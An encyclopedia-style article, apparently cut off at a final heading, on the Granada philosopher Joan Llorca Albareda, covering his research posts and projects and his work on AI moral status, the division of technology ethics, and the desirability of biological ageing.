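# Joan Llorca Albareda, philosopher of technology at the University of Granada

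## Career at the University of Granada and the question of moral status

Joan Llorca Albareda is a philosopher at the University of Granada who works on applied ethics, the philosophy of technology and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). His best-known papers are about whether an AI system could matter morally for its own sake, so that people would owe something to the system itself and not only to its owner or users. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists eighteen of his works from 2022 to 2025. Five have "moral status" in the title, four are about ageing, and the rest include papers on care robots, virtual assistants, responsibility and dignity, as well as a couple of book reviews.

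### Posts and doctoral work

Llorca Albareda is in the Department of Philosophy I at the University of Granada. The university's research portal entry, *Joan Llorca Albareda*, lists him in the area of moral philosophy on a predoctoral contract, and its staff page of the same title identifies the contract as an FPU (*Formación de Profesorado Universitario*, or training of university teachers). The Spanish government awards these contracts competitively, and its 2022 call, the Ministerio de Universidades' *Contratos predoctorales para la Formación de Profesorado Universitario-FPU 2022*, offered 900 across all fields. Each contract funds doctoral research and training in university teaching, with some extra money for mobility. His contract, FPU22/03178, appears in the funding note of *Introducing Complexity in Anthropology and Moral Status*, a short reply to a critic that he published in February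 2024.

His first listed publication, from 2022, is a review of *Más (que) humanos* ("More (than) human"), a collection on human enhancement edited by the Granada philosopher Francisco Lara and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. By autumn 2023 he was in Granada's doctoral programme in philosophy, which holds an annual week for students to defend research plans and present articles in progress. The timetable for the University of Granada's *Semana del Doctorado 2023* (2023) lists his paper on AI and the end of human work for 9 November, with Javier Rodríguez Alcázar and Pedro Francés Gómez, both of his department, as commentators. The journal *Topoi* published the paper as *The Ethical Paradox of Automation* (2025) on 20 August 2025. Another doctoral-week timetable from the University of Granada lists him on a panel about "applied relational ontology", which is roughly the attempt to describe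 things through their relations before their separate natures.

FiloLab, the university's research unit of excellence in philosophy, still described him as a predoctoral researcher when it announced the *Topoi* article on 3 September 2025 (FiloLab, *Publicación*, 2025). The department's 2026 listing gives his research lines as applied ethics, philosophy of technology and the ethics of AI, but no job title (University of Granada, *Grupos y líneas de investigación*, 2026). The public record does not include his first degree, master's degree, thesis title or supervisor, or any thesis defence, research stay or new post in 2026.

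### The groups and the projects

The same listing places him in two research groups, GETTEC and FiloLab. GETTEC, the *Grupo de Investigación en Ética Tecnológica*, is a technological ethics group with five members in the department. Besides Llorca Albareda and Lara, they are Aníbal Astobiza, who also works on the philosophy of cognitive science, Gonzalo Díaz Cobacho, who studies the end of life and the determination of death, and Pablo Neira Castro, who works on human enhancement. FiloLab is broader and includes most of the department, including people who study logic, language and physics. The Spanish association for ethics and political philosophy (AEEFP) chose Granada for its January 2025 congress. Its call, *XXII Semana de Ética y Filosofía Política* (2024), linked to both groups and listed theories of moral status among the topics.

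Lara directs GETTEC. He is professor of moral philosophy in the department and, according to the University of Granada's *Francisco Lara* page, one of FiloLab's guarantor researchers. Much of his work concerns moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argued that AI could do this better than human teaching only if it strengthened people's capacity to reflect and decide for themselves. A system that steers behaviour directly does not meet this condition, even if the behaviour is good. Lara thought most existing proposals, both biomedical and AI-based, also failed to meet it because they disregarded personal autonomy.

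That argument explains the order of the funded projects fairly well. The first, BIOethAI+ (2017–2019), dealt with AI and the biotechnology of moral enhancement. By the time of its successor, EthAI+, the team had concluded that altering people's biology without their active participation could not count as proper moral enhancement. The University of Granada's page on EthAI+ describes the alternative as a machine that talks a decision through with its user in the manner of Socrates and remains an assistant throughout. The project aimed to find out whether such an assistant was practically and ethically feasible. According to a department page headed with the name of another grant, *Genetic Technologies in Assisted Human Reproduction*, EthAI+ ran from June 2020 to June 2023 under Lara with 23,776 euros of ministry money, a modest sum for three years and some fifteen people.

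SOCRAI3 was based on the same idea but had different funders, the regional government of Andalusia and the European Regional Development Fund. Its full title translates as "Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence: ethical aspects of a Socratic virtual assistant". It overlapped with EthAI+, since Jon Rueda, then a doctoral researcher at Granada, credited both projects in an article submitted in January 2022.

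Llorca Albareda is not on the EthAI+ team lists. His involvement begins with the next project, AutAI, which runs from 2023 to 2026, led by Lara and Blanca Rodríguez López and funded by Spain's national research agency. His February 2024 reply credits both AutAI and SOCRAI3.

AutAI also centres on autonomy, but aims to protect people rather than improve them. On the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Autonomy*, the team begins by arguing that too many studies either announce that AI will have good or bad consequences or draw ethical conclusions from one particular system, while leaving their concepts vague. The team plans to start with the concept of autonomy, develop an "eclectic" account that combines the strengths of rival theories, and use it to derive criteria for telling when AI threatens a person's autonomy and when it helps. It will then apply these criteria to recommender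 systems, social robots and virtual reality, propose ethical principles for their design and use, and examine what putting those principles into practice would require technically, politically and in education.

AutAI has two leaders, an investigation team of four and a work team of eighteen. The work team includes Llorca Albareda, Rueda, Savulescu and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology whose theory of moral status Llorca Albareda has disputed. Llorca Albareda's name is on six of the fourteen distinct publications on the project's page, a large share for one member of a team that size. At the project's seminar on technological ethics in Granada in May 2024, he gave one paper alone, on responsibility for what AI does, and another with Pablo García-Barranquero, on ageing in the digital era. Both have since become journal articles. The project's stated theme is AI's effect on human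 autonomy, but at least three of his six publications fit it only loosely, because they are about what, if anything, humans might owe to AI.

Rueda is the other important collaborator at this stage. In that January 2022 article, he described himself as a predoctoral researcher in philosophy at Granada, funded by a La Caixa foundation fellowship and working at the intersection of bioethics, the ethics of emerging technologies and the philosophy of biomedical innovation. The University of Granada's *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with Joan Llorca Albareda* lists him as a researcher there in 2022–2023, with two joint publications, both from 2023. A third, a 2025 paper on dignity, has thirteen authors, including Lara and Coeckelbergh.

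### Moral status, and two accounts of where it comes from

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it something directly. On most views, beating a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog itself, and perhaps the neighbour too, whereas smashing the neighbour's bicycle wrongs only the neighbour. There can be good reasons to treat a thing well even if it has no moral status. Kant thought that cruelty to animals was wrong because it hardens people towards one another, and one could say the same about kicking a lifelike robot. That would be a duty concerning the robot but owed to other people.

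The commentary *Contesting the Consciousness Criterion*, one of Llorca Albareda's 2023 publications, argues that the idea of moral status arose only once people began to ask about the moral weight of non-human beings, as in animal ethics. Philosophers needed the concept mainly for hard cases and had little use for it when they were discussing only adult humans.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or harm. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for what it does. Most adults are both, but a newborn baby is only a moral patient because it cannot yet act rightly or wrongly.

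AI raises the possibility of the reverse case, an agent that is not a patient, which is part of why it is awkward for existing theories. Animals entered the debate because they can suffer, whereas AI systems enter it because they show signs of agency. In their 2023 chapter *The Moral Status of AI Entities*, Llorca Albareda, García and Lara observe that non-biological entities can now act and decide rationally, and ask whether such entities have, or could have, the properties that moral consideration requires. Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Anthropological Crisis or Crisis in Moral Status*, likewise begins from signs in AI of properties central to moral agency. Whether an AI system can be wronged is a separate question, and a system might reason well for a very long time without providing much evidence about it.

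The usual way to answer is the property view, which holds that a being has moral status because of features it possesses. Applied to AI it yields an argument with two premises:

1. A being has moral status if and only if it has property Y.
2. AI systems can have Y.

It follows that AI systems can have moral status. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it may look, since it doesn't establish whether any current system has moral status.

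The first dispute is over which property gives a being moral status. Utilitarians have mostly chosen sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, while Kantians have chosen rationality, or the ability to set one's own ends. The choice matters a great deal for AI, because a machine might easily qualify as rational without being sentient at all.

The phrase "if and only if" also combines two claims, that anything with Y has moral status and that nothing without Y does. The argument for including AI needs only the first of these. To exclude AI, a sceptic needs the other claim and must also deny the second premise. One can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, someone might think that sentience guarantees moral status but leave open that some other feature could too, in which case showing that a machine feels nothing would not settle whether it has moral status.

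Whether the second premise is true depends on what Y requires. If consciousness depends on how a system processes information, silicon is no obstacle in principle, but if it depends on living tissue, the premise is false for any computer. People infer one another's feelings from behaviour and a shared biology. An AI system lacks that biology, and its behaviour is a poor guide when it has learned to talk about feelings from the writings of people who have them. One could therefore accept both premises and still not know which machines, if any, have moral status. If the property view is right, it also has practical consequences. According to the automation paper, full automation would need conscious, rational machines, which people ought not to treat as mere instruments.

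The relational view begins from these difficulties. Its two best-known defenders in the AI debate are Coeckelbergh and the American philosopher David Gunkel. Both think the search for Y is backwards, because moral status arises from how others relate to a being and not from its own features. In *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), Coeckelbergh argued that people meet a being as a pet, a pest, a colleague or a tool, within a way of living and talking that has already given it a place. They don't first meet it as a neutral bundle of properties and then work out its status. A pig and a dog may be equally capable of suffering, but people treat them differently for reasons that have little to do with comparing their minds.

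In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel drew on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when another being confronts us and calls for a response, before we know what kind of being it is. In Gunkel's version, people respond first and discuss the being's properties afterwards, often to justify what they have already decided. He also distrusts lists of properties required for moral status because people who already had that status wrote them, and past lists excluded women, slaves and foreigners as well as animals.

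A relational theory bases an AI's moral status on something people can observe. No one may ever know whether a companion robot is conscious, but people can see how its owner lives with it. However, moral status then seems to depend on the attention of others. An animal may suffer without anyone knowing, or a whole society may agree to treat a person as a thing. Most people would say that these beings already have a claim on others, who are failing to meet it. A defender of the relational theory can reply that the society ought to relate to the person differently, but must then explain why, and the obvious answer is something about the person. Llorca Albareda finds a purely relational theory inadequate for AI but does not want to return to properties alone. In 2024 he argued for a hybrid view, on which both properties and relations help to ground moral status.

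## Joint papers on AI, technology ethics and ageing, 2023–2024

Llorca Albareda came to the hybrid view after a year of writing mostly with other people. The University of Granada lists eight publications by him for 2023. Six have co-authors, three are short replies to other philosophers, and two survey the debate on AI and moral status, showing how he classified the positions before he took one.

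### Sorting the debate on AI

*The Moral Status of AI Entities*, written with Paloma García and Lara, starts with agency. On a mentalist account, an AI system could be a moral agent only if conscious mental states lay behind its actions. Anti-mentalists think the right kind of behaviour is enough. In the best-known version of this view, from 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed judging agency at a chosen "level of abstraction", a fixed set of features that an observer attends to. A program that responds to its surroundings, acts without outside prompting and adapts its own rules may count as an agent at one level, though it looks purely mechanical at the level of its code.

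To show why the level matters, the authors borrow a case from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. A man learns after years of marriage that his wife is a robot with no mind, although she has always behaved as if she had one. The authors think that, intuitively, he would not stop considering her morally, and that this intuition puts serious limits on theories that look only at inner states. The intuition may be weaker evidence than they think, because the husband might go on treating her well out of love or because he doubts the discovery, and neither would show that a mindless being can be wronged.

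In an endnote, the authors also define a conscious mind as a biological one. They acknowledge that some philosophers allow for a full mind with no biological basis, but choose the narrower definition because the field has not agreed. This choice matters because it means that no computer can be an agent on the mentalist account, whatever it does, and they never have to ask whether silicon could support consciousness. Yet they also report that many philosophers have argued that AI may one day have the inner properties of a moral person, though few think any system has them already.

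They do take a position on responsibility, arguing that an AI system can hardly qualify as responsible for what it does. That leaves a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm and nobody seems a fair target for blame. One way to fill it is strict liability, which makes someone answer for a harm without blaming them. The authors follow the philosopher Maximilian Kiener in saying that strict liability normally applies when the offence is not very serious, it carries little stigma, and those who answer for it are usually those who benefit most. A death caused by an autonomous weapon is far from meeting these conditions. The authors note that the gap might also close if AI one day acquires what it lacks or if people change what they mean by responsibility.

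Llorca Albareda and his co-authors treat moral patiency separately. They note that before AI, artefacts had no moral status in Christian ethics, Kantianism or utilitarianism, because artefacts lack properties such as sentience and rationality.

Llorca Albareda and his co-authors discuss Lantz Fleming Miller's argument that machines lack human rights because people make them for a purpose. The obvious objection is that parents sometimes have a child for a purpose too, perhaps to take over the farm, and the child still has rights. Miller answers that rights depend on the origin of the kind. Natural selection, which has no aims, produced the human species, whereas AI as a kind exists because people wanted it for something. This answers the objection about the farmer's child, but it is hard to see why the history of a kind should matter so much. If we learned that someone had bred the first humans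 as labourers, few people would conclude that humans have no rights.

The chapter ends with Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, whose relational view it presents as a response to the problems with property-based views. It also allows for positions between the two, which it calls "quasi-ontological". Some virtue ethicists, for example, emphasise people's relations with robots but tie those relations to a property such as moral agency. A year later, Llorca Albareda himself held an intermediate position of this kind.

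His solo work in 2023 was more cautious. *Moral status of artificial intelligence entities*, a nine-page article in Spanish for the journal *Disputatio*, connects the AI debate with the origins of the concept of moral status and sorts the literature into three approaches. It presents artificial entities as candidates for moral consideration because they might have the properties on which moral status depends. So he still framed the question in terms of the property view, and he aimed to organize the debate.

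The debate remains unsettled. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) restate the relational view and repeat Gunkel's objection that property-based criteria, including sentience, exclude too many beings. Sentience is an odd criterion to include in that objection, since Peter Singer used it to extend moral consideration to animals. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) defends the opposing view, that a social robot's moral status should depend on its rationality, autonomy and self-awareness rather than its relationships with humans.

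### Whether consciousness should decide

Among philosophers who accept the property view, consciousness is the most popular candidate for the property that gives a being moral status. In *Contesting the Consciousness Criterion*, Llorca Albareda and Díaz-Cobacho (2023) reject it as the test for non-humans. Their three-page comment in *AJOB Neuroscience* appears to answer Shepherd's *Non-human moral status*, judging by its subject and the issue it was published in.

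Shepherd challenges the claim that something must be phenomenally conscious to have moral status. Something is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in its mental states. He can accept that consciousness is enough for moral status, but he doubts that it is necessary, or at least that anyone knows this well enough to base policy on it.

He argues partly from illusionism, the theory that phenomenal consciousness does not exist and that minds misrepresent their own states as having it. If illusionism is true, either nobody has moral status or something other than consciousness provides it. Hardly anyone will accept the first option. If the second is right, philosophers who thought consciousness was necessary for moral status picked out the wrong feature of their own minds. The argument has little force for people who find illusionism unbelievable.

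His argument from ignorance should worry more of them. People often test the necessity claim by imagining a zombie, a being that functions exactly as they do but experiences nothing, and its interests seem not to matter. But people learn what is valuable in their own mental lives through introspection, which reaches only conscious states. If unconscious desires had value too, introspection wouldn't reveal it, so the zombie's life would seem empty whether or not it contained anything of value.

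Shepherd also describes two non-conscious creatures. One is about as simple as a snail, with some 60,000 neurons. The other gains knowledge, carries out long-term plans and raises its young. He asks whether it would be all right to exterminate them to clear a field for a mediocre music festival. If consciousness is necessary for moral status, killing either is morally like moving a rock. Shepherd leans towards the view that at least the sophisticated creature deserves protection.

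Llorca Albareda and Díaz-Cobacho call their own approach "more radical". They start from the claim that philosophers needed the concept of moral status only when they began to ask about non-humans. This suggests one reason for going further, since a criterion that people reach by inspecting their own minds is strange to apply to beings whose minds, if any, may be very different. Shepherd's alternatives, such as having plans or satisfying desires, are still features of a creature's psychology, and a more radical critic could ask whether moral status might depend on something else.

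Defenders of consciousness have a good answer to a different complaint, that nobody can tell which animals and machines are conscious. Dung (2022), in *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status*, distinguishes the ground of moral status, which is whatever gives a being that status, from the criterion people use to recognise it. Being H2O is what makes something water, but people usually recognise water by its look and taste. Suppose that sentience is the ground of moral status (Dung uses "sentience" for any capacity for conscious experience) and that someone proposes a more measurable criterion, F, such as behaving like a being that everyone already accepts as a moral patient. There are two possibilities:

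1. F reliably goes together with sentience. Then F is a way of detecting sentience, and the complaint that nobody can detect it was false.
2. F does not reliably go together with sentience. Then F picks out the wrong beings.

The difficulty of measuring sentience is no reason to replace it with another criterion. This argument works well against people who want a new criterion merely because it is easier to apply. It does not work against Shepherd, because it depends on the premise that sentience is the ground of moral status. Dung acknowledges that this premise rests mainly on a deep-seated intuition, and Shepherd is asking whether that intuition is trustworthy.

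A defender could also object that a chess program has goals in a thin sense, yet hardly anyone thinks that beating it harms it. Shepherd therefore needs to explain how sophisticated a goal must be before frustrating it matters morally. Levy (2024) nevertheless supports Shepherd in *Consciousness ain't all that*, arguing that many consciousness-based accounts beg the question and cannot explain apparent differences in moral status between and within species. He urges philosophers to take seriously the idea that moral consideration is based on functional properties, meaning what a mind does rather than how it feels. An AI system could have many such properties without feeling anything.

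### Whether each technology needs its own ethics

The other 2023 commentary is about the field of technology ethics. In 2022 Henrik Sætra and John Danaher complained that the field was splitting into too many branches. They listed nine: engineering, computer, AI, robot, machine, information, data, digital and internet ethics. The borders between these are vague, and specialists in different branches work on the same problems, such as privacy and human obsolescence, without talking to one another. Sætra and Danaher concluded that most of the branches were unnecessary and that philosophers should discuss the shared problems at a more general level.

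Llorca Albareda and Rueda replied quickly in *Divide and Rule?* (2023), which *Philosophy & Technology* received on 30 January 2023 and accepted four days later. They begin by noting that all nine branches chosen as examples deal with engineering or computing. The list leaves out nanoethics, neuroethics and the ethics of genetics, which are easier to tell apart. Early neuroethicists argued at length about whether their field had a subject of its own, and Llorca Albareda and Rueda think its separate status is now justified.

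This reply shows that a branch can have a clear subject, but it doesn't defend the branches that Sætra and Danaher criticized, and Llorca Albareda and Rueda admit that some of those have a problem with borders. One of their examples also counts slightly against them. They point out that criticism of far-fetched scenarios in nanoethics applies equally well to genetics, so there is no need to work it out again. That is a good reason for people in different branches to talk to each other, but it is also what one would expect if the problem belonged at the general level.

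Their argument about method is better. Following the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp, they distinguish externalism, the view that applied ethics applies general principles to cases, from internalism, the view that its norms come from the practice itself. Sætra and Danaher show that pure internalism fails, since the branches take much of their content from general ethics. But a mixed view is also possible, under which a branch can share most of its problems with other branches and still have something of its own to study.

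Llorca Albareda and Rueda support this with the "empirical turn" in the philosophy of technology, whose proponents study particular artefacts instead of technology as one abstract force. Peter-Paul Verbeek's well-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which presents the fetus as a patient and its parents as people with a decision to make, an effect that a general theory of technology would probably not have predicted.

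They also deny that a discipline needs sharp borders, because sciences share concepts all the time and applied ethics changes as technology puts people in new situations. They think each branch should instead be clear about how it relates to the others. This seems right but incomplete, since it gives no way to tell when there are too many branches, and they are relaxed about a future "Virtual Reality Ethics". A later commentary, *To each technology its own ethics?*, sides with Sætra and Danaher. It classifies the whole ethics of technology as a subsidiary form of applied ethics and concludes that dividing it further by type of technology is inappropriate.

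Llorca Albareda and Rueda also wrote "Ethics of Virtual Assistants" with Juan Ignacio del Valle, a chapter of about twenty pages in the same Springer book series as the chapter on moral status. It was a natural subject at Granada, where Lara's group was working on an assistant that would help people reason about moral decisions. In early 2023 the most familiar virtual assistants were still Siri and Alexa, which mostly answered short requests. Current assistants can work through long tasks using a person's files and accounts, and may take many steps before the user looks at the result. Lara's distinction between helping people to decide and steering what they do is harder to apply when the assistant makes some of the decisions itself.

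### Ageing

The ageing papers come from a collaboration with Pablo García-Barranquero, a philosopher at the University of Málaga. In *Is Ageing Undesirable?* (2023), García-Barranquero, Llorca Albareda and Díaz-Cobacho ask whether a person would lose anything valuable if medicine could slow or stop ageing. They leave aside whether death is bad and how longer lives would affect society. They prefer the word "undesirable" to "bad" because they worry that calling ageing bad would encourage contempt for the old.

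They reject two common arguments against intervening in ageing. The first is that ageing is natural and therefore not a disease. They answer that a condition is a disease because it harms the body's functioning, and that many natural things, such as earthquakes, are not good. The second is Francis Fukuyama's warning of a "Giant Nursing Home", a society whose members live fifty or sixty years longer in poor health. They reply that longer life need not mean longer frailty, and point to experiments in which mice lived longer without being frail for longer.

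They have more respect for the argument that old age brings goods of its own. The philosopher Christine Overall mentions having grandchildren, keeping up friendships over many years and seeing life from a richer perspective. Ageing then looks both desirable and undesirable. They call this the paradox of ageing and resolve it by distinguishing chronological ageing, the passage of time since birth, from biological ageing, the build-up of cellular damage. Having grandchildren and long friendships takes time but doesn't require cellular damage, and treatment would reduce the damage without affecting chronological ageing. The two kinds of ageing have already separated to some extent, since the average sixty-year-old is now in better condition than a sixty-year-old was sixty years ago.

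That leaves biological ageing with only its harms. Some are direct, such as the pain of a damaged joint, and others are indirect, such as being unable to exercise or manage the day without a carer because of that joint. Llorca Albareda and his co-authors add that people want good things to lie ahead of them, so a stage of life in which everything of value is in the past is itself a harm.

Some philosophers reply that bodily decline prepares people and their families for death. The authors answer that attitudes to death vary between cultures and that some young people face it calmly. Nancy Jecker objects that moral theories favour the values of middle age, such as autonomy, over those of old age, where dignity matters most. The authors think Jecker takes biological old age as given, whereas they ask whether people should want to keep it.

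The argument's weak point is that the paper assigns every good to chronological ageing, so a single good that depends on the body's ageing would be a counterexample. Räsänen (2023), in *When biological ageing is desirable?*, offers several. He imagines April, a ten-year-old with an incurable condition that stops her biological ageing. She will never go through puberty or have an adult body, and almost everyone would think this unfortunate. Among adults, he says, older people need less sleep and so have more time for what they value, and some women are relieved that they can no longer become pregnant after menopause. He agrees that biological ageing is often bad for people, but would let individuals judge whether it is undesirable overall.

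García-Barranquero, Llorca Albareda and Díaz-Cobacho (2024), in *Is ageing still undesirable?*, reject both kinds of example. They argue that the objection based on the whole ageing process, including childhood, depends on a dubious conception of ageing and would be morally empty even if one accepted that conception. In *On Ageing and Maturing*, William Simkulet similarly argues that Räsänen confuses ageing with maturing. April misses out on growing up, which is different from missing out on wear and tear. This is a fair answer, although Räsänen had invited the confusion by describing ageing as a lifelong process. It also makes the thesis that ageing is undesirable less surprising, since few people want cellular damage for its own sake.

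Llorca Albareda and his co-authors reply to the adult examples by arguing that Räsänen's reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. One could argue, for instance, that if a loss becomes desirable whenever it has a welcome effect, then so does a broken leg that keeps someone out of a war. The sleep example is also doubtful, because older people may sleep less without needing less. Menopause is harder to dismiss. For a woman who is glad to be free of the risk of pregnancy, the benefit comes from the change in her body, not from the number of years she has lived. Biological ageing could still be undesirable overall, but the claim that none of the goods of ageing depend on it seems too strong.

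In *Old by obsolescence*, Llorca Albareda and García Barranquero (2024) consider what other people think of the old, a social dimension that both papers above leave out. They start from John Rowe and Robert Kahn's model of "successful aging" and object that it pays little attention to social structures. They argue that modern societies have built old age into their institutions and associate it with being unproductive and out of date. Digital technology changes so fast that people who are still young in years and in body can fall behind, and so may feel old and be seen as old by others. Llorca Albareda and García Barranquero call this the paradox of ageing in the digital era.

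If they are right, better medicine alone would not keep people from growing old in this sense. A treatment that kept a fifty-year-old's cells perfectly healthy would not change an employer's view that her skills are out of date.

The argument is conditional, and the evidence so far concerns older people. *The digital dividend of the views on aging* reports that older adults in China who used digital technology felt younger than those who did not, with a smaller difference among the very old. *How perceiving pace of social change affects loneliness* examines "psychological obsolescence" as a predictor of loneliness in later life, and mentions earlier findings that link it to lower use of technology. Both results fit the idea that falling behind technologically makes people feel old, though feeling old might also make people use technology less. Neither result shows that falling behind makes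 people in their thirties feel old.

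## The 2024 argument for combining properties and relations

Llorca Albareda first defended the hybrid view in *Anthropological Crisis or Crisis in Moral Status*, which *Philosophy & Technology* published online on 18 January 2024. "Anthropology" here means the philosophical study of what a human being is. The article returns to moral status only after a history of answers to that question, which takes up about half its length.

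### The supposed crisis and the six models

Philosophers have often defined human beings by a property that only humans had, such as rationality or moral agency. Now AI shows signs of having such properties too. According to Llorca Albareda, someone then usually proposes a different property that sets humans apart, and if that fails, a longer list. If the list also fails, they have to admit that nothing important separates humans from AI. He thinks this crisis is only apparent, because it depends on the unnecessary assumption that having some property is what makes a being human.

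Probably not everyone in the debate assumes this. A utilitarian who asks whether a machine can suffer isn't trying to define the human being, and Peter Singer's case for animals depended on keeping the two questions separate. The diagnosis fits much better with people who tie moral status to moral agency, and Llorca Albareda mainly has them in mind.

He then points out that philosophers of technology already had other pictures of what humans are, which he calls anthropological models. He compares them by three criteria. One is the "anthropological gradient", or how much humans and technologies differ, which ranges from being entirely separate kinds of thing to having no distinction at all.

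Another criterion is how a philosopher understands technology. Instrumentalists see it as a neutral means, while substantivists think it has a character of its own that directs how people live. Pluralists look at particular technologies and find different values in each. Llorca Albareda divides pluralists into weak pluralists, who think designers can choose those values, and strong pluralists, who think nobody fully controls the values because people use technologies in many settings.

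The remaining criterion comes from the American philosopher Don Ihde, who listed four relations people can have with a technology. They can perceive through it, as with a cane, or read it, as with a thermometer. They can interact with it as if it were someone else, or live with it in the background, as with a thermostat.

Combining the criteria gives six models:

| Model | Humans and technology | Example |
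|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Humans think and choose, and tools are neutral things that serve their ends | A hammer, which does what a bare hand can't |
| Industrial | Technology forms one system that surrounds people and shapes how they live | Work and home life in a city that runs on electricity |
| Phenomenological | Humans remain at the centre of experience but perceive the world through technology | A blind person's cane, which extends touch |
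| Postphenomenological | Humans and technologies are distinct but shape each other | The ultrasound scan in pregnancy |
| Symmetrical | Both are parts of networks and get their properties from their place in them | A speed bump that makes drivers slow down |
| Cyborg | A machine with the right properties counts as human, and one without them is a tool | A future AI as intelligent as a person |

The models are in roughly historical order. Ihde is the main phenomenologist, Verbeek developed the postphenomenological model, and the symmetrical model is from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Each of these models gives more weight to relations than the one before. The cyborg model, which Llorca Albareda finds in the debate on AI and moral status, breaks the trend. It occupies both ends of his gradient, since a machine that passes the test is no different from a human and a machine that fails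 is completely different. "Cyborg" is an odd name for this model, because Donna Haraway had used the cyborg to blur borders and this model draws a very sharp one.

### The paradox

Llorca Albareda uses Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman's example of a refrigerator to show what the cyborg model leaves out. Most people would describe a refrigerator as a machine that keeps food cold, which it can do only if the socket, the wiring and the power station all work. Those work only if technicians install and maintain them properly and customers behave more or less as expected. A list of the refrigerator's own features would miss most of these conditions.

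He adds Latour's argument that modern engineering became powerful by separating technical questions from human ones, but filled the world with things that are both technical and human. Llorca Albareda draws a paradox from this: just as people and technologies have become more closely intertwined than ever, the arrival of highly intelligent machines has led philosophers to stop paying attention to the relation between them and return to examining the properties of each.

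He makes the same point about morality with Verbeek's example of the ultrasound scan. A purely technical description would leave out the emotion parents feel on seeing the fetus at about its real size and the way the scan turns the fetus into a patient. Another example, from Lucas Introna, is plagiarism software. It determines in practice what counts as plagiarism, and it may flag people writing in a second language because they rely more on common phrases.

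These examples show that technology changes what people notice morally, but the claim that relations give anything moral status needs further argument. People who disagree about abortion can look at the same scan, and someone who thinks an early fetus has no moral status will say that the image changed the parents, not the fetus. The example also doesn't address the scanner's own moral status. Llorca Albareda avoids the cruder mistake of arguing that moral concern should keep expanding because it has expanded in the past. He claims that an account of humans and technologies is incomplete without their relations. This seems right, but it leaves nearly everything about moral status to the article's last few pages.

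### Why relations are not enough

At this point he could have joined Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. He gives three arguments for not doing so.

The anthropological argument draws on thinkers such as Martin Heidegger and Arnold Gehlen, who described humans as open or undetermined, without a fixed nature. Llorca Albareda replies that a being may need consciousness or rationality to be open in this way. A child can grow up into almost any human culture, but a kitten raised in the same house can't, so the openness presumably depends partly on the child. Being undetermined might also be a property.

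His ontological argument extends this to everything that enters into relations. Latour's speed bump makes drivers obey a traffic rule only because it is hard. A foam one would have the same place on the road and in the traffic code, but drivers would soon ignore it.

The ethical argument comes from earlier critics of the relational view. If moral status depended only on how people relate to a thing, people could, in Vincent Müller's example, treat pencils as persons and persons as pencils without making any mistake. Deciding which relations are valuable also seems to require a being with experiences, so the relational view still relies on a property, though one that belongs to the person doing the valuing.

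In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) answer very similar objections from Henrik Sætra, Sven Nyholm and Abootaleb Safdari. They say they never wanted to do without properties, only to treat them as the outcome of people's responses rather than the starting point. They add that nobody has access to what a thing is in itself, only to how it appears.

This greatly weakens the speed bump argument, since they can agree that it is hard. It is less effective against the ethical argument. People who come to believe that lobsters feel pain, after years of boiling them alive, usually think they have discovered that they were wrong. If the response produces the morally important properties, it is hard to see what they were wrong about.

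Coeckelbergh answers the charge of relativism by saying that moral status, once a community has established it in speech and practice, becomes a social fact that no individual can change at will. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish fictional legal persons such as companies, which the law creates, from human beings, whose personhood the law only recognises. Coeckelbergh's account fits companies well, because a company exists whatever any one person thinks of it, but a legislature can still abolish it. Llorca Albareda's objection amounts to saying that a community cannot create or abolish a being's moral status in this way.

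### The two hybrid options

He therefore turns to hybrid views, and suggests that they have had little influence partly because philosophers have not looked closely at what a property is. Some properties are intrinsic and depend only on the thing itself. Dispositional properties are capacities to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can gain or lose them as it develops or its surroundings change. Even the speed bump's hardness is dispositional, because the same object might be fragile on another planet.

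Llorca Albareda gives two versions of the idea that intrinsic properties make valuable relations possible. In the first, a being needs certain properties to take part in a relation. John Danaher has argued that people can be friends with robots, but Nyholm objects that friendship has to be authentic and mutual, which seems to require a mind. In the second, a being needs certain properties to give value to something else. Here Llorca Albareda follows the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that people can value a thing for its own sake even though they are the source of its value.

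Llorca Albareda only briefly develops the relations-first option, in which relations make valuable dispositional properties possible. He models it on G. E. Moore's idea of an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. When someone enjoys a painting, for example, the state of mind and the canvas have little value separately but a great deal together. He adds that many morally important properties, such as character traits, are dispositions that depend on a person's history. An AI system that enters into certain relationships may likewise acquire dispositions that are valuable within those relationships.

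Llorca Albareda also departs from Moore, apparently without noticing, when he writes that the value of the whole determines the value of the parts. Moore thought that a part has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it, and that the extra value belongs to the whole alone. On his view, a machine with no value of its own would still have none as part of a valuable relationship.

This example is not from the article. Tomás, a widower, has talked to the same companion chatbot every evening for two years. It remembers his wife's name and has become good at detecting when he is low and changing the subject to football.

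The properties-first option starts with whether the chatbot has the kind of mind that friendship requires. If it doesn't, Tomás has something that resembles a friendship, and the chatbot gains nothing morally from it. He can still value the chatbot for its own sake, as he might value his wife's letters. That gives other people a reason not to delete it, but they would owe this to Tomás.

The relations-first option gives more weight to the two years. The chatbot's way of responding to Tomás is a disposition that a new copy of the same program would lack, and that disposition is valuable because of what happens between them. If the company wiped the chatbot's memory, something valuable would be lost and Tomás would have grounds for complaint. It is much less clear that the chatbot would, since the value could belong entirely to the relationship.

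### Whether the options are really hybrid

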